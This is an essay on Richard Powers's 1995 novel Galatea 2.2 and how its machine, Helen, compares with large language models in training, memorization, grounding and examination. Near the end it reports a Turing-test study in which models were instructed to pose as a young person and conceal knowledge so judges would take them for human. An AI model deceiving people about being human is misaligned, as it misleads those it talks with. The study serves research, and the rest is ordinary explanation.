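# Richard Powers's Galatea 2.2 and large language models

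## The novel and its reputation since ChatGPT

*Galatea 2.2*, published in 1995, is a novel by the American writer Richard Powers in which a novelist and a scientist train a computer program on English literature until it can sit a graduate examination in the subject. The title comes from the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his ivory statue of a woman. A goddess brings the statue to life, and later tradition calls it Galatea. Critics liked the book when it appeared. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in fluent prose, several writers have described the novel as a forecast of such programs. They don't all have the same part of the book in mind, and the description is more accurate for some parts than for others.

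### The story

The narrator, called Rick here to distinguish him from the author, shares Powers's name and much of his life. After writing four novels, Rick returns from the Netherlands to "U.", the Midwestern university where he once studied, which closely resembles the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He has a year there as humanist-in-residence at a huge research institute. He means to write a fifth novel but cannot get past its first line.

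Philip Lentz, a sarcastic cognitive neurologist who uses computers to model the brain, works down the hall. Lentz bets his colleagues that within ten months he can build a machine that can interpret any passage on the reading list for the Master's examination in English. *Novelist Takes a Modern Chip At Ovid's 'Galatea'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes his boast that the machine will comment on literature at least as smoothly as a twenty-two-year-old. A judge will compare its answer with a real student's. This is a version of the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written answers can pass for a person's. Lentz builds the machine, and Rick, who has read the books, teaches it.

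They go through a series of lettered programs called implementations, or Imps. The early ones babble. The eighth, Imp H, asks Rick whether it is a boy or a girl. He says it is a little girl and names it Helen. Rick reads her the classics, then the news, and finally tells her the story of his own life. Helen takes the examination against A., a graduate student with whom Rick has fallen hopelessly in love, and withdraws from a world she has learned too much about. Rick discovers that the scientists had been testing him as well as the machine, and finds that he can write again.

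Much of the book has nothing to do with computers. In flashbacks, Rick tells of C., whom he met at U., lived with in Boston and followed to her family's town in the Netherlands. She helped him through his first novels. She wanted children, he did not, and she left him for another man. In *Galatea 2.2 by Richard Powers* (Dactyl Review, 2019), the novelist V. N. Alexander thought this sub-plot irrelevant. A reader objected in the comments that the two stories are one, because Rick refuses C. a child and then makes one in Helen.

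Lentz also has a personal interest in how a mind depends on its wiring. His wife, Audrey, lives in a nursing home with brain damage from a loss of oxygen and recognizes him only occasionally. In *Artificial Humanities*, the literary scholar Nina Beguš (2025) points out that Powers contrasts Audrey, who has all her senses but forms no new memories, with Imp H, a machine that can link anything with anything but has hardly any senses.

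### Networks, weights and language models

Lentz's machine is a neural network, a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit receives signals from others, multiplies each signal by the strength of the link it arrived on, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a signal on. Suppose signals of 1, 0 and 1 arrive over links of strength 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2. The total is 0.3, so a unit with a threshold of 0.25 sends a signal and one with a threshold of 0.4 does not.

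Those strengths are the network's weights, and they hold everything it has learned. A training procedure sets them, rather than a person. It presents an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can handle cases it wasn't trained on. Powers gives a fair account of this in the passages that Dactyl Review reprints. "Nowhere did the programmer determine the outcome," he writes of such networks.

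A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, is a neural network with billions of weights, trained on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. After "just a matter of", for instance, "time" should get a much higher probability than "giraffe". Developers usually then train the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it answers people instead of just continuing their sentences.

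Helen and ChatGPT are therefore both networks that learn language from examples and store it in their weights. Powers chose this approach before it became dominant. In 1995 that outcome was not certain, since much of the artificial intelligence of the preceding decades had consisted of rules that programmers wrote.

### How the book looked before ChatGPT

The first reviewers admired the novel without treating it as a prediction. Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times called it "a lively tour de force", and the Los Angeles Times Book Review called it "terse and heartbreaking". Macmillan's *Galatea 2.2* page still quotes both. An anonymous review in Publishers Weekly, *Galatea 2.2* (1995), praised the way Powers tries to make the novel itself conscious while Rick tries to do the same for a computer, but found the academics two-dimensional and Rick's passion for A. "simply unaccountable". The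 book became a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award.

The novel also found readers among scientists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote widely on consciousness and machines, sent Powers an eight-page fan letter, which he updated years later as *Astride the Two Cultures* (2003).

These readers mostly discussed consciousness and love. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer called the book "at last, a love story". Switch's review, *Galatea 2.2 by Richard Powers* (1996), described its premise as the idea that a computer can become aware of itself whether or not anybody intends it. These readers paid little attention to the idea of a machine that writes passable prose about literature for anyone who asks.

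Alexander's review is the most useful for measuring the change because it dates from three years before ChatGPT. Alexander admired the novel's description of neural networks and thought that AI had not moved far beyond it, but found that the plot looked silly by 2019. Helen learns from one man reading to her for about a year, plus a couple of newspaper CD-ROMs, yet she outperforms Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, voice assistants that had vast numbers of users to learn from. On this view, Helen's fluency was the fantastic element in *Galatea 2.2*.

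ChatGPT made fluency like Helen's ordinary. Alexander's other objection, that Helen learns far too much from far too little material, has held up better, because the models that matched her were trained on trillions of words.

### What recent writers credit it with

Some reviewers of Powers's *Playground* (2024), another novel about AI, treat *Galatea 2.2* as background and don't call it prophetic. In the Los Angeles Times review *Richard Powers' latest epic*, David L. Ulin cites it only to show how long the subject has fascinated Powers. *Electric sheep* (2024), in Australian Book Review, opens with Helen and her canonical texts.

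*Bad Readers*, an essay on chatbots published in The New York Review of Books in autumn 2024, makes a bolder claim, that Powers "anticipated ChatGPT thirty years ago". Its only evidence is a clause saying that a character named Richard Powers takes on the education of an AI named Helen. That description is accurate, and the claim holds if "anticipated" means that Powers imagined a network that learns from text and then answers questions about it.

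The essay mainly argues that chatbots have no knowledge at all, because they string words together according to statistics on how people have strung them together before. This makes the comparison more awkward, since Powers had already made Lentz say something very similar about human beings. "We all spout our canned and thumbnailed scripts," Lentz tells Rick, and he compares human comprehension to buckshot. On this matter, *Galatea 2.2* anticipated the debate over ChatGPT at least as well as it anticipated the technology. Lentz is a provocateur, and a speech in a novel is not evidence about brains, but he raises a point that the essay does not answer. Describing a mechanism as statistical does not settle whether it understands anything, unless one can also show that people understand in some other way.

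The Spanish newspaper El País, which interviewed Powers late in 2024, credited the novel with describing the training of a generative AI, a program that produces text or images. The novel does describe training at length. Whether Rick's lessons resemble the training of a language model is harder to answer, and depends on the details of how he teaches.

*Read Against the Machine* (2026), an essay in the student magazine The Bubble, calls the novel "oddly prophetic" for anticipating chatbots that copy human speech patterns. The essay describes such a chatbot as a search engine with a personality laid on top. This is a poor description of both Helen and language models, which can compose an answer without looking anything up. The essay also says that Helen writes "extremely detailed, moving essays" on subjects such as grief. Her writing may be moving, but her examination answer, as quoted in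 Dactyl Review, is only five sentences and forty words long, and her other work consists largely of short paraphrases and questions. A present-day chatbot would write more about the same passage within seconds, and the essay seems to have read ChatGPT's habits back into the novel.

The essay makes a smaller error of the same kind when it places Helen's sentence "I don't want to play anymore" in a period when she is still learning to write. Beguš finds it on page 314 of 329, where it marks Helen's withdrawal. The Bubble essay also states with certainty that Helen feels nothing, but Powers leaves the question open, and Rick never finds out whether she does.

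Beguš makes the most careful claim about the novel. In *Artificial Humanities*, a study of how fiction has shaped AI, she identifies Helen as the first Galatea in fiction to be an artificial neural network. She repeats the point in the Nautilus interview *Making AI More Human*, adding that this artificial woman learns from language and literature. A claim that Helen was the first of her kind among fictional Galateas is much easier to defend than a claim that the novel was prophetic.

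Beguš also compares Rick with a real engineer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote about his conversations with a language model in 2020 and 2021. Agüera y Arcas reported that the feeling was "undeniably that of talking to a person" and called the model "she", much as Rick makes Helen a girl on the spur of the moment. The novel fits these later facts closely, since Rick gives Helen a sex, a name and, in his imagination, the face of a woman he once loved, based on typed and spoken words. But Rick's attachment counts for less as a forecast than his choice of machine, because people had responded to machines in the same way since the mid-1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple conversation program, and users treated it as a person.

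### A misattributed line and what models keep

*Bad Readers* begins with an experiment that is already dated. A character in *Playground* complains that people supposedly need "an artificial nanny app" to digest facts for them. The essayist posted the line on social media, and a reader replied that ChatGPT had attributed it to Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*. The essayist then asked two chatbots for the source. ChatGPT named *Annie Bot* by Sierra Greer and added a confident paragraph on how the line fitted the book's themes. Gemini gave *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey as the "likely" source. The authors are real, but the line does not appear in any of their books.

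A day later ChatGPT did better. It admitted that it could not place the exact words, and it suggested two works on similar themes.

The experiment was a flawed test of memory because *Playground* was new, and a model cannot recall a book that came out after its training ended. The chatbots' mistake was to give a plausible title instead of saying they didn't know. Today's models have training data from well after 2024, and chatbots can search the web for the answer instead of relying on memory. A search for the nanny line may well lead straight to the essay. The misattributions from the autumn of 2024 therefore don't show how a chatbot would do now.

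The essayist also tested ChatGPT on an older quotation, John J. Carty's remark about planting "avenues of oaks". Carty was once chief engineer of AT&T, but ChatGPT attributed the remark to the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted. The essayist concludes from such failures that language models do not retain all the text they learn from, and store statistical relationships between words "rather than storing the actual words".

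In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books is present in 14 models with published weights. They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the whole run only about once in 200 tries. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token and hardly ever happens by chance.

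Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the book.

Cooper and colleagues tested models that only continue a text, not chatbots, which have had further training in conversation. Naming the author of an isolated sentence is also a different task from continuing it, so the study does not make the Carty error surprising. But it does rule out the idea that a network's weights hold only general patterns of language. The weights contain some books nearly word for word, and researchers do not fully understand why those books and not others. The essayist's picture is close to what technology companies have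 argued in court when authors sue them over copyright.

### Whether a machine can have a new idea

A sceptic may suspect that a model that can recite a book can do nothing else. The Bubble asks whether a machine can research, understand and consolidate concepts to create "a new, expanded idea", and answers, "As of right now, in 2026, no."

In mathematics, a counterexample had existed since December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), published in Nature, described FunSearch, a system that paired a language model with an automatic evaluator. The model wrote short programs, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the best went back to the model as material for further attempts. One task concerned cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no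 three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch built a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. FunSearch relied on people to choose the problem and write the evaluator, but no earlier text contained the 512-point set.

The Bubble's author was thinking mainly of literary research and criticism, where the case is less clear. A computer can check a cap set point by point, but there is no comparable check for a reading of *The Tempest*, the play from which Helen's examination passage comes. Lentz and his colleagues have to settle their bet by a human judge's preference between the answers.

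## How Helen is taught and how a language model is trained

Rick teaches as a patient tutor would. He reads a passage aloud, asks the machine to paraphrase it, and corrects the mistakes. In Dactyl Review, Alexander traced the method to Turing, who proposed in 1950 that engineers write a program like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing an adult's mind directly. Developers of language models use no tutor during the long first stage of training. They do some tutoring late in the process, when the network can already write.

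### Helen's education

The first implementations progress from babble to two-word sentences. Imp E learns to talk more or less from print alone. By Imp H the program has grown so large that it runs on computers all over the university. It has a voice and an artificial eye on a long cord, through which it is shown the campus. The narrator says of neural networks in general that "Surprises emerged with scaling up the switchboard."

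Chen, a colleague at the institute, doubts that the project can work. Chen says networks can manage groups of simple sentences, but not the rest: "Metaphor, complex syntax: far from. Decades!" This was about right outside the novel, since OpenAI released GPT-3 twenty-five years after the book was published. In *Inside the Mind of an AI*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2022) counted GPT-3 among the first programs to rival people in their use of language.

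Lentz asks less of the machine than Chen does. Arnaud Regnauld's *« Personne ne va s'évader de la prison de la langue »* (2021) discusses a passage in which Lentz tells Rick that the machine needs no sensations and doesn't have to think. It only has to be an honest apple sorter, which files a statement under a general heading and fetches a ready-made critical comment to match. Regnauld similarly sees Helen's answers as well-chosen arrangements of quotations from the books that are her only experience of the world. A language model can recite text, as Cooper and colleagues showed, but it computes each word afresh from its weights instead of fetching a stored comment.

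Helen's reading begins with stories, which teach her right from wrong. "Tell another one," she demands. Rick moves on to the classics and spends much of his effort on idioms, which a table of word meanings can't explain. Her training also includes the newspaper CD-ROMs. Alexander noticed that her paraphrases are poetic and attributed this to her reading, which was allusive and included no technical manuals.

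Rick explains to Diana Hartrick, another researcher at the institute, how the machine learns from a correction. The network sends the error backward from the output, layer by layer, and adjusts every link that contributed to it. This is backpropagation, and Rick's account of it is sound.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a single unit. In the earlier example, weights of 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2 turned signals of 1, 0 and 1 into a total of 0.3. If the total should have been 0.5, the error is 0.2. The procedure changes each weight by the error times the signal that arrived on that link, times a small step size, here 0.1. The weight of 0.5 rises to 0.52 and the weight of −0.2 rises to −0.18. The weight of 0.9 does not change, because the signal on that link was 0. The new total is 0.34, which is closer to the target. Units in the middle of a large network have no target of their own, so the procedure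 calculates each one's share of the error by passing the error back along the links in proportion to their weights.

Rick also cites Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two units whenever they fire together. The rule needs no trainer or correct answer. Language models learn by backpropagation instead.

### The science of the time

Powers was drawing on recent work. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had argued for connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units, in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). That year Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams also published the paper that established backpropagation as a way to train such networks. Hayles recounts that they stressed that the units between input and output come to represent useful features of the task.

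One chapter by Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more. Once the training included many regular verbs, the network began to add *-ed* to irregular ones it had previously got right, as small children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the abrupt change in the training verbs had caused this. If they were right, the choice of which verbs to teach first affected what the network did. Rick's reading list is based on a similar idea.

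*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turned written English into speech. It took in seven letters at a time and learned by practice which sound belonged to the middle one. The more words it had learned, the better it pronounced new ones. Early in training its output sounded like babbling, much like that of the first implementations in the novel. NETtalk had no information about what the words meant.

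Jeffrey Elman came closer to a modern language model in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", ran them together without a break, and trained a small network to predict each next word. The network could not always predict correctly, because many words can follow "woman". Elman found that its internal activity separated nouns from verbs and living things from lifeless ones, with smaller clusters for such things as food and breakable objects. The words had no labels, so the network had only their order to learn from.

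The training task behind ChatGPT appeared in print five years before *Galatea 2.2*, though only with a tiny vocabulary. Powers has Rick train Helen on a different task, made up of questions, answers and corrections.

### Predicting the next token

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace word prediction to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on telegraphy and telephones, and explain it with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. For decades, programs predicted words by counting. To estimate how likely "Call me Ishmael" was, a program looked up how often "me" came after "Call" in some collection of text, and how often "Ishmael" came after "me". The standard version looked back two words. If "Call me Ishmael" did not occur in the collection, the count was zero and the program had little basis for an estimate. A neural network estimates the probability from patterns it has learned, so it can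 handle sequences that nobody has written. It can also look back much further, up to millions of words in some of today's models.

After each prediction, the training procedure computes the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model did:

loss = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Suppose the text reads "Call me Ishmael" and "Ishmael" is a single token. If the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make "Ishmael" more probable after "Call me". Once the probability reaches 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Every doubling of the probability lowers the loss by 0.69.

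The correction is larger when the model was further off, because its calculation starts from the gap between *p* and 1. That gap is 0.75 at the beginning of this example and 0.5 at the end. A model therefore learns mostly from words it did not expect.

A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text. The text supplies the right answer, so software can train the model on a whole library without a person marking its predictions. Rick has to think of a question, judge Helen's paraphrase and come up with a better one, and he can do this only as fast as he can talk.

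Rick's work has a closer counterpart in fine-tuning. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had turned GPT-3, which only continued texts, into a model that followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to only some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own attempts from best to worst. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A modest amount of correction was effective because the network had already learned English from raw text. Powers gets the tutoring roughly right but leaves out most of the earlier learning that it depends on.

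Networks of Helen's generation could hardly have been trained on a whole library. They processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow, and Hayles notes that they had difficulty linking words that were far apart, such as a pronoun and its noun. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, calculates how relevant every other word in a passage is to each word. In "the big red dog", for example, it can link "the", "big" and "red" to "dog". During training, a computer can do these calculations for a whole passage at once, which made it practical to train on very large collections of text.

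### Helen's seven million words

If Rick read aloud to Helen for eight hours a day over 100 days, a generous estimate, he would get through 7.2 million words at 150 words a minute. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a usual rule of thumb for English, that is 27 trillion words. This is nearly four million times as much as Rick's total, and he would need about a million years to read it aloud at the same pace.

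The newspaper CD-ROMs narrow the gap somewhat. A disk of that period held about 650 megabytes, enough for roughly 100 million words of plain text. Two full disks would give Helen about thirty times as many words as Rick could speak to her, but Qwen3's training text would still be more than 100,000 times larger than hers.

Researchers have tested what a network can learn from so little. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training text to the amount of language a child might encounter. Its main text track allows 100 million words, and its smallest allows 10 million, which is close to the amount Helen receives without the disks. The text includes transcribed conversation, speech to children, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and the model passes if it assigns a higher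 probability to the correct sentence.

Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who reported on the first round, found that the winning systems outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Even the 10-million-word entries scored far above chance on grammar. A network can learn much of English syntax from a corpus of Helen's size, so Alexander's objection that she learns too much from too little applies to what she does with her sentences, not to their grammar. No BabyLM system has come close to discussing Shakespeare, though the tests didn't measure that ability.

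The first round also bears on the order of Helen's lessons. Many entrants tried what Rick does, starting with easy material and moving on to harder texts, as a child must. Warstadt and colleagues judged these attempts largely unsuccessful, with modest gains in a few cases.

### How much of the training text is literature

Rick taught Helen literature, so the common description of her as having learned from it is fair to his lessons. By word count, though, she may have learned mostly from newspapers, if the disks were anywhere near full.

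Novels mattered most in training early language models. OpenAI trained the first GPT, in 2018, on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels. Google used BookCorpus and Wikipedia to train BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Roland and So describe BookCorpus as popular fiction of the early 2010s, with plenty of romance and fantasy. These books differed from those on a graduate reading list.

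Roland and So wanted to know what the novels had contributed. (Roland works at the university on which Powers based U.) They trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three quarters Wikipedia and one quarter novels. They tested both by hiding words in novels that were in neither training set. The Wikipedia version predicted 54 percent of the hidden words correctly, and the mixed version 66 percent. The average loss was 2.38 for the Wikipedia version and 1.66 for the mixed version. This difference is about the same as the drop in the "Ishmael" example, so the mixed version typically gave the true word about twice the probability.

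More surprisingly, although the mixed version did slightly worse overall on Wikipedia itself, at 63 percent against 65, it was better at a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could". It was worse at some proper names. Roland and So take this to mean that fiction taught the model to keep track of people through a text and to handle the way they talk and reason. When they had the models generate sentences, the Wikipedia version produced facts about elections and pop singles. About half the mixed version's output contained dialogue, including the line "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits."

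The experiment shows a real effect of fiction on a small model from 2018. Roland and So go further and write of a "massive preponderance" of fiction in the training data of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. They cite a figure of about a third of its roughly 170,000 books. But Meta reported that books made up only 4.5 percent of the training mix, with most of the rest coming from web pages. If a third of that was fiction, fiction made up about 1.5 percent of the training data. For GPT-3, Hayles puts books of all kinds at 16 percent. The leading companies no longer publish such breakdowns, so fiction's share of the training data for current models is unknown. It is probably not large, since there are not enough novels to fill tens of trillions of tokens.

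### Words before things

Rick comes to see a deeper problem with how Helen is taught. A brain deals with the world long before it has names for anything in it, but with Helen, he reflects, "Words came first: the main barrier to her education." She makes correct sentences, but she can tell a thing from a process only by how the words behave in a clause.

Hayles built her 1999 reading of the novel around this reversal. Children feel the pounding heart and short breath of running before they can describe them. Helen has to reconstruct running from sentences, and revise her understanding when Rick corrects her. Hayles did not accept Rick's word "disembodied", though. Helen exists on hundreds of computers, and when the institute receives a bomb threat by phone, Rick realizes that he can't carry her out. She is physical, but human language developed around a different kind of body. When Rick calls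 English a "chocolaty mess", a human reader can draw on memories of taste and stickiness, but Helen can only relate the phrase to other words.

Hayles later made much the same argument about GPT-3. A child learns "cup" as someone lifts a cup to the child's mouth, and continues to associate the word with that movement and that person. GPT-3 connects the word "tree" with "bark", "leaves" and "roots", but not with an actual tree. Hayles called the result a "systemic fragility of reference" and thought it would usually show within a couple of paragraphs. In her example, GPT-3 writes that it is not conscious and cannot feel anything, and then that it is replying only "to defend my honor".

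This is not a very good example, because nobody learns what honor is by touching it, and a robot with hands might have written the same sentence. Later models also write at much greater length without such lapses, so their prose no longer shows that they lack a body.

Hayles has since put more weight on what language models can do. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she reports asking ChatGPT to interpret *The Figure in the Carpet*, a Henry James story famous for its ambiguity. She concludes that the models have cognitive abilities and that their texts are more than projections of probability. Her definition of cognition requires an organism to sense, interpret, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn, and it includes bacteria and plants. She also holds that each species lives in a world constructed by its own senses, which no other species can fully enter.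 On these terms, a program could be cognitive without sharing the human world, which is close to her view of Helen in 1999.

People's sentences carry traces of how the world is arranged, so a network that becomes good enough at predicting them may recover some of that arrangement. This is a good reply to the claim that words lead only to other words. Elman's network had already grouped words for edible things together after training only on sentences.

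Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the idea in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. They then trained small separate programs to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and these made few errors. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, so it was evidently using something like a board. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported a similar finding for geography. They trained a simple program to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models as they processed the places' names, and the program worked for places left out of its training.

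These experiments are strong evidence that a network trained on text can know something about how the world is laid out. They are weaker evidence that it can know what chocolate tastes like. A city's position is defined by its relations to other places, and text preserves relations well, but it is much harder to say what would count as recovering a taste.

Developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and Helen has an artificial eye. Such input may supply part of what Hayles found missing, but it doesn't easily solve the problem. When the BabyLM organizers added a track for text with images in 2024, no entry beat the baseline models they provided.

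Rick and Lentz argue over the same gap after Rick asks, "How do you feel, little girl?" and Helen answers, "I don't feel little girl." In Regnauld's account, Lentz thinks her words refer to nothing, while Rick thinks she is speaking about herself. Regnauld points out that her broken grammar could mean either that she is not a little girl or that she has no feelings at all. The methods that Li and colleagues used might show whether a network like hers represents itself, but they could not show whether it feels anything. In her examination answer, Helen writes about what others can hear and touch.

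## The examination and Helen's withdrawal

Helen has already tried to give up once before she writes that answer. In the last part of the novel, she asks questions about herself, refuses to go on, comes back and then shuts down. The meaning of this part depends a good deal on the order of events.

### Helen's questions

Helen's questions begin when Rick quotes Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist who escaped from slavery, on how learning to read makes a person free forever. Helen replies that this "means I want to be free". According to Beguš, this is the first time Helen calls itself "I". Soon afterwards it asks whether it is a boy or a girl. According to the plot summary on Goodreads, a book review site, it also demands to know its race and its reason for existing.

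Rick answers the question about sex at once. He had earlier thought of the machine as "son of G", so "girl" was not the obvious reply. The critic Kathleen Fitzpatrick, whom Beguš cites, suspects that he had already made up his mind. Agüera y Arcas instead asked the language model, and wrote that it preferred "she". But a model trained on human writing will usually answer such a question, and the answer reveals little about the model. Developers give today's assistants a name in training or in instructions placed before the conversation, so the assistants rarely need to ask what they are called.

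At first Rick shelters Helen by giving her great books but not the news. When he finally lets her read the news, she comes across a story about a driver who beat another into a coma after a minor collision. She says, "I don't want to play anymore," and stops responding.

Beguš connects "play" with the imitation game, Turing's name for his test, and calls the sentence Helen's last words. But Helen returns for the examination twelve pages later and leaves a farewell, which Jennifer Rhee quotes in *Misidentification's Promise*.

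### The experiment on Rick

Rick kept worrying about Helen even after the bomb threat proved false, and he insisted to Lentz that she was conscious. Lentz replied that all the meanings were Rick's: "You've been supplying all the anthro, my friend." The episode gave Rick a clue to the purpose of the bet. Before Helen comes back, Diana Hartrick asks him whether he really thinks the bet was about the machine, and he concludes that it was "about teaching a human to tell".

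Rhee calls this the Richard test. Lentz wanted to see whether a man who understood how a network adjusts its weights would still come to treat one as a person. Rick does, and Rhee's evidence is that he calls Helen "H.", with a period, in the sentence where she shuts herself down. Hayles had noticed that the initials of the women Rick loves, such as C. and A., are written with a period, while those of the implementations, such as Imp H, are not.

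Technical knowledge does less than one might expect to stop people from treating a program as a person. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program, but asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, after he became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because its replies described a fear of being turned off.

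Many people hold a much milder version of the belief Rick shows when he panics over a bomb threat. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US adults for a study published in 2024, and about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has experiences. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more experience to it.

### Five sentences on The Tempest

As the examination approaches, Rick gives Helen 600 scanned books on CD-ROM. He admits that this is a form of cheating, since it turns her test into "an open-book exam" while A. must rely on memory. *Parody as Cultural Memory in Richard Powers's Galatea 2.2* (Rosu, 2002) discusses this passage at length. As the passage explains, Helen has not learned the books, but finds a text through an index and then feeds it to her own input layers to think it over. This is one of the closest technical matches in the novel,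 because a chatbot with a search tool works in much the same way. Software finds a document and adds its text to what the model reads, and the weights don't change.

The examination's only question is two lines from *The Tempest*. Caliban, an islander enslaved by the magician Prospero, tells frightened newcomers that "the isle is full of noises" and that the noises do no harm. The choice suits Helen because, as Beguš points out, Prospero taught Caliban to speak, just as Rick taught her, and Powers describes Caliban as "a monster who isn't supposed to be able to say anything that beautiful".

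Helen doesn't analyze the speech. She begins, "You are the ones who can hear airs," and writes that people can feel fear or take courage, and can hold, break and mend things. She says she has never felt at home and calls the world "an awful place to be dropped down halfway". At the bottom of the page she tells Richard to take care and adds, "See everything for me," before shutting herself down.

The judge correctly picks A.'s answer as the human one. Powers does not print that answer, but the narrator calls it a "more or less brilliant New Historicist reading", meaning that it treats the play as a product of the politics of its time, and says that A. dismisses any promise of transcendence. Readers compare Helen's actual words with a one-line description of A.'s, and most will prefer Helen's. But the judge's task was to identify the student, and Helen's first word, "You", shows that she is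 not human.

Fitzpatrick reads the ending as a double victory for humanism, because the human writes better than the machine and the machine restores the reader's faith in truth and beauty. Rhee thinks the two sides are not so clearly divided, since the machine holds the traditional humanist view of literature and the human student rejects it.

Powers set up another irony much earlier. In a conversation that Rosu quotes, Lentz jokes that a network could pass for a literary theorist if he moved "privilege" and "reify" up its list of common verbs and retrained it. A.'s essay is the kind of criticism Lentz thought easiest to fake. A present-day model asked to interpret the same two lines would probably write an essay much closer to hers than to Helen's.

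### How models do in real contests

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 people, some of them students and the rest recruited from an online platform. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. A program that judges could not tell from a person would be picked about 50 percent of the time, so judges identified GPT-4.5 as human more often than the actual people it was paired with.

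Those scores depended on instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it was told little more than to convince the judge that it was human, GPT-4.5 scored only 36 percent. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model given only the basic instructions, scored 21 percent, about the same as ELIZA's 23 percent.

Most judges made small talk. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, presumably because a model playing a person invents them. Judges did better when they reasoned that a witness who didn't know something was probably a person, so a model had to hide some of its knowledge. Helen hides nothing and volunteers exactly what she lacks. She also plays only one game, with one judge. Even GPT-4.5 lost 27 percent of its games, so one defeat is weak evidence about a contestant's ability.

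Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested literary writing more directly. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing and three language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared unlabeled pairs of human and machine excerpts, choosing the better imitation and the better writing in each. The readers were 28 people with MFA training, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

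At first the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison.

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When trained readers judged style, they chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74 percent of the time. The odds ratio for that result is 8.16, which could be mistaken for eight readers in nine choosing the machine. The odds were 2.85 to 1 for the machine's excerpt and 0.35 to 1 for the writer's, and 2.85 divided by 0.35 is about 8. The table converts the results into the share of comparisons that the machine won.

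| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General, style | 51% | 80% |
| General, quality | 57% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, trained readers went from disliking the machine's imitations to preferring them, though their preference on quality was modest. Clichés explain part of the change. Detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and trained readers had marked down the prompted excerpts that were easiest to detect. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

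The excerpts were short, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested could not keep up a long narrative without help. The experiment also didn't require anyone to interpret a text, which was Helen's task. But it shows that a machine's literary prose can impress people who read a lot.

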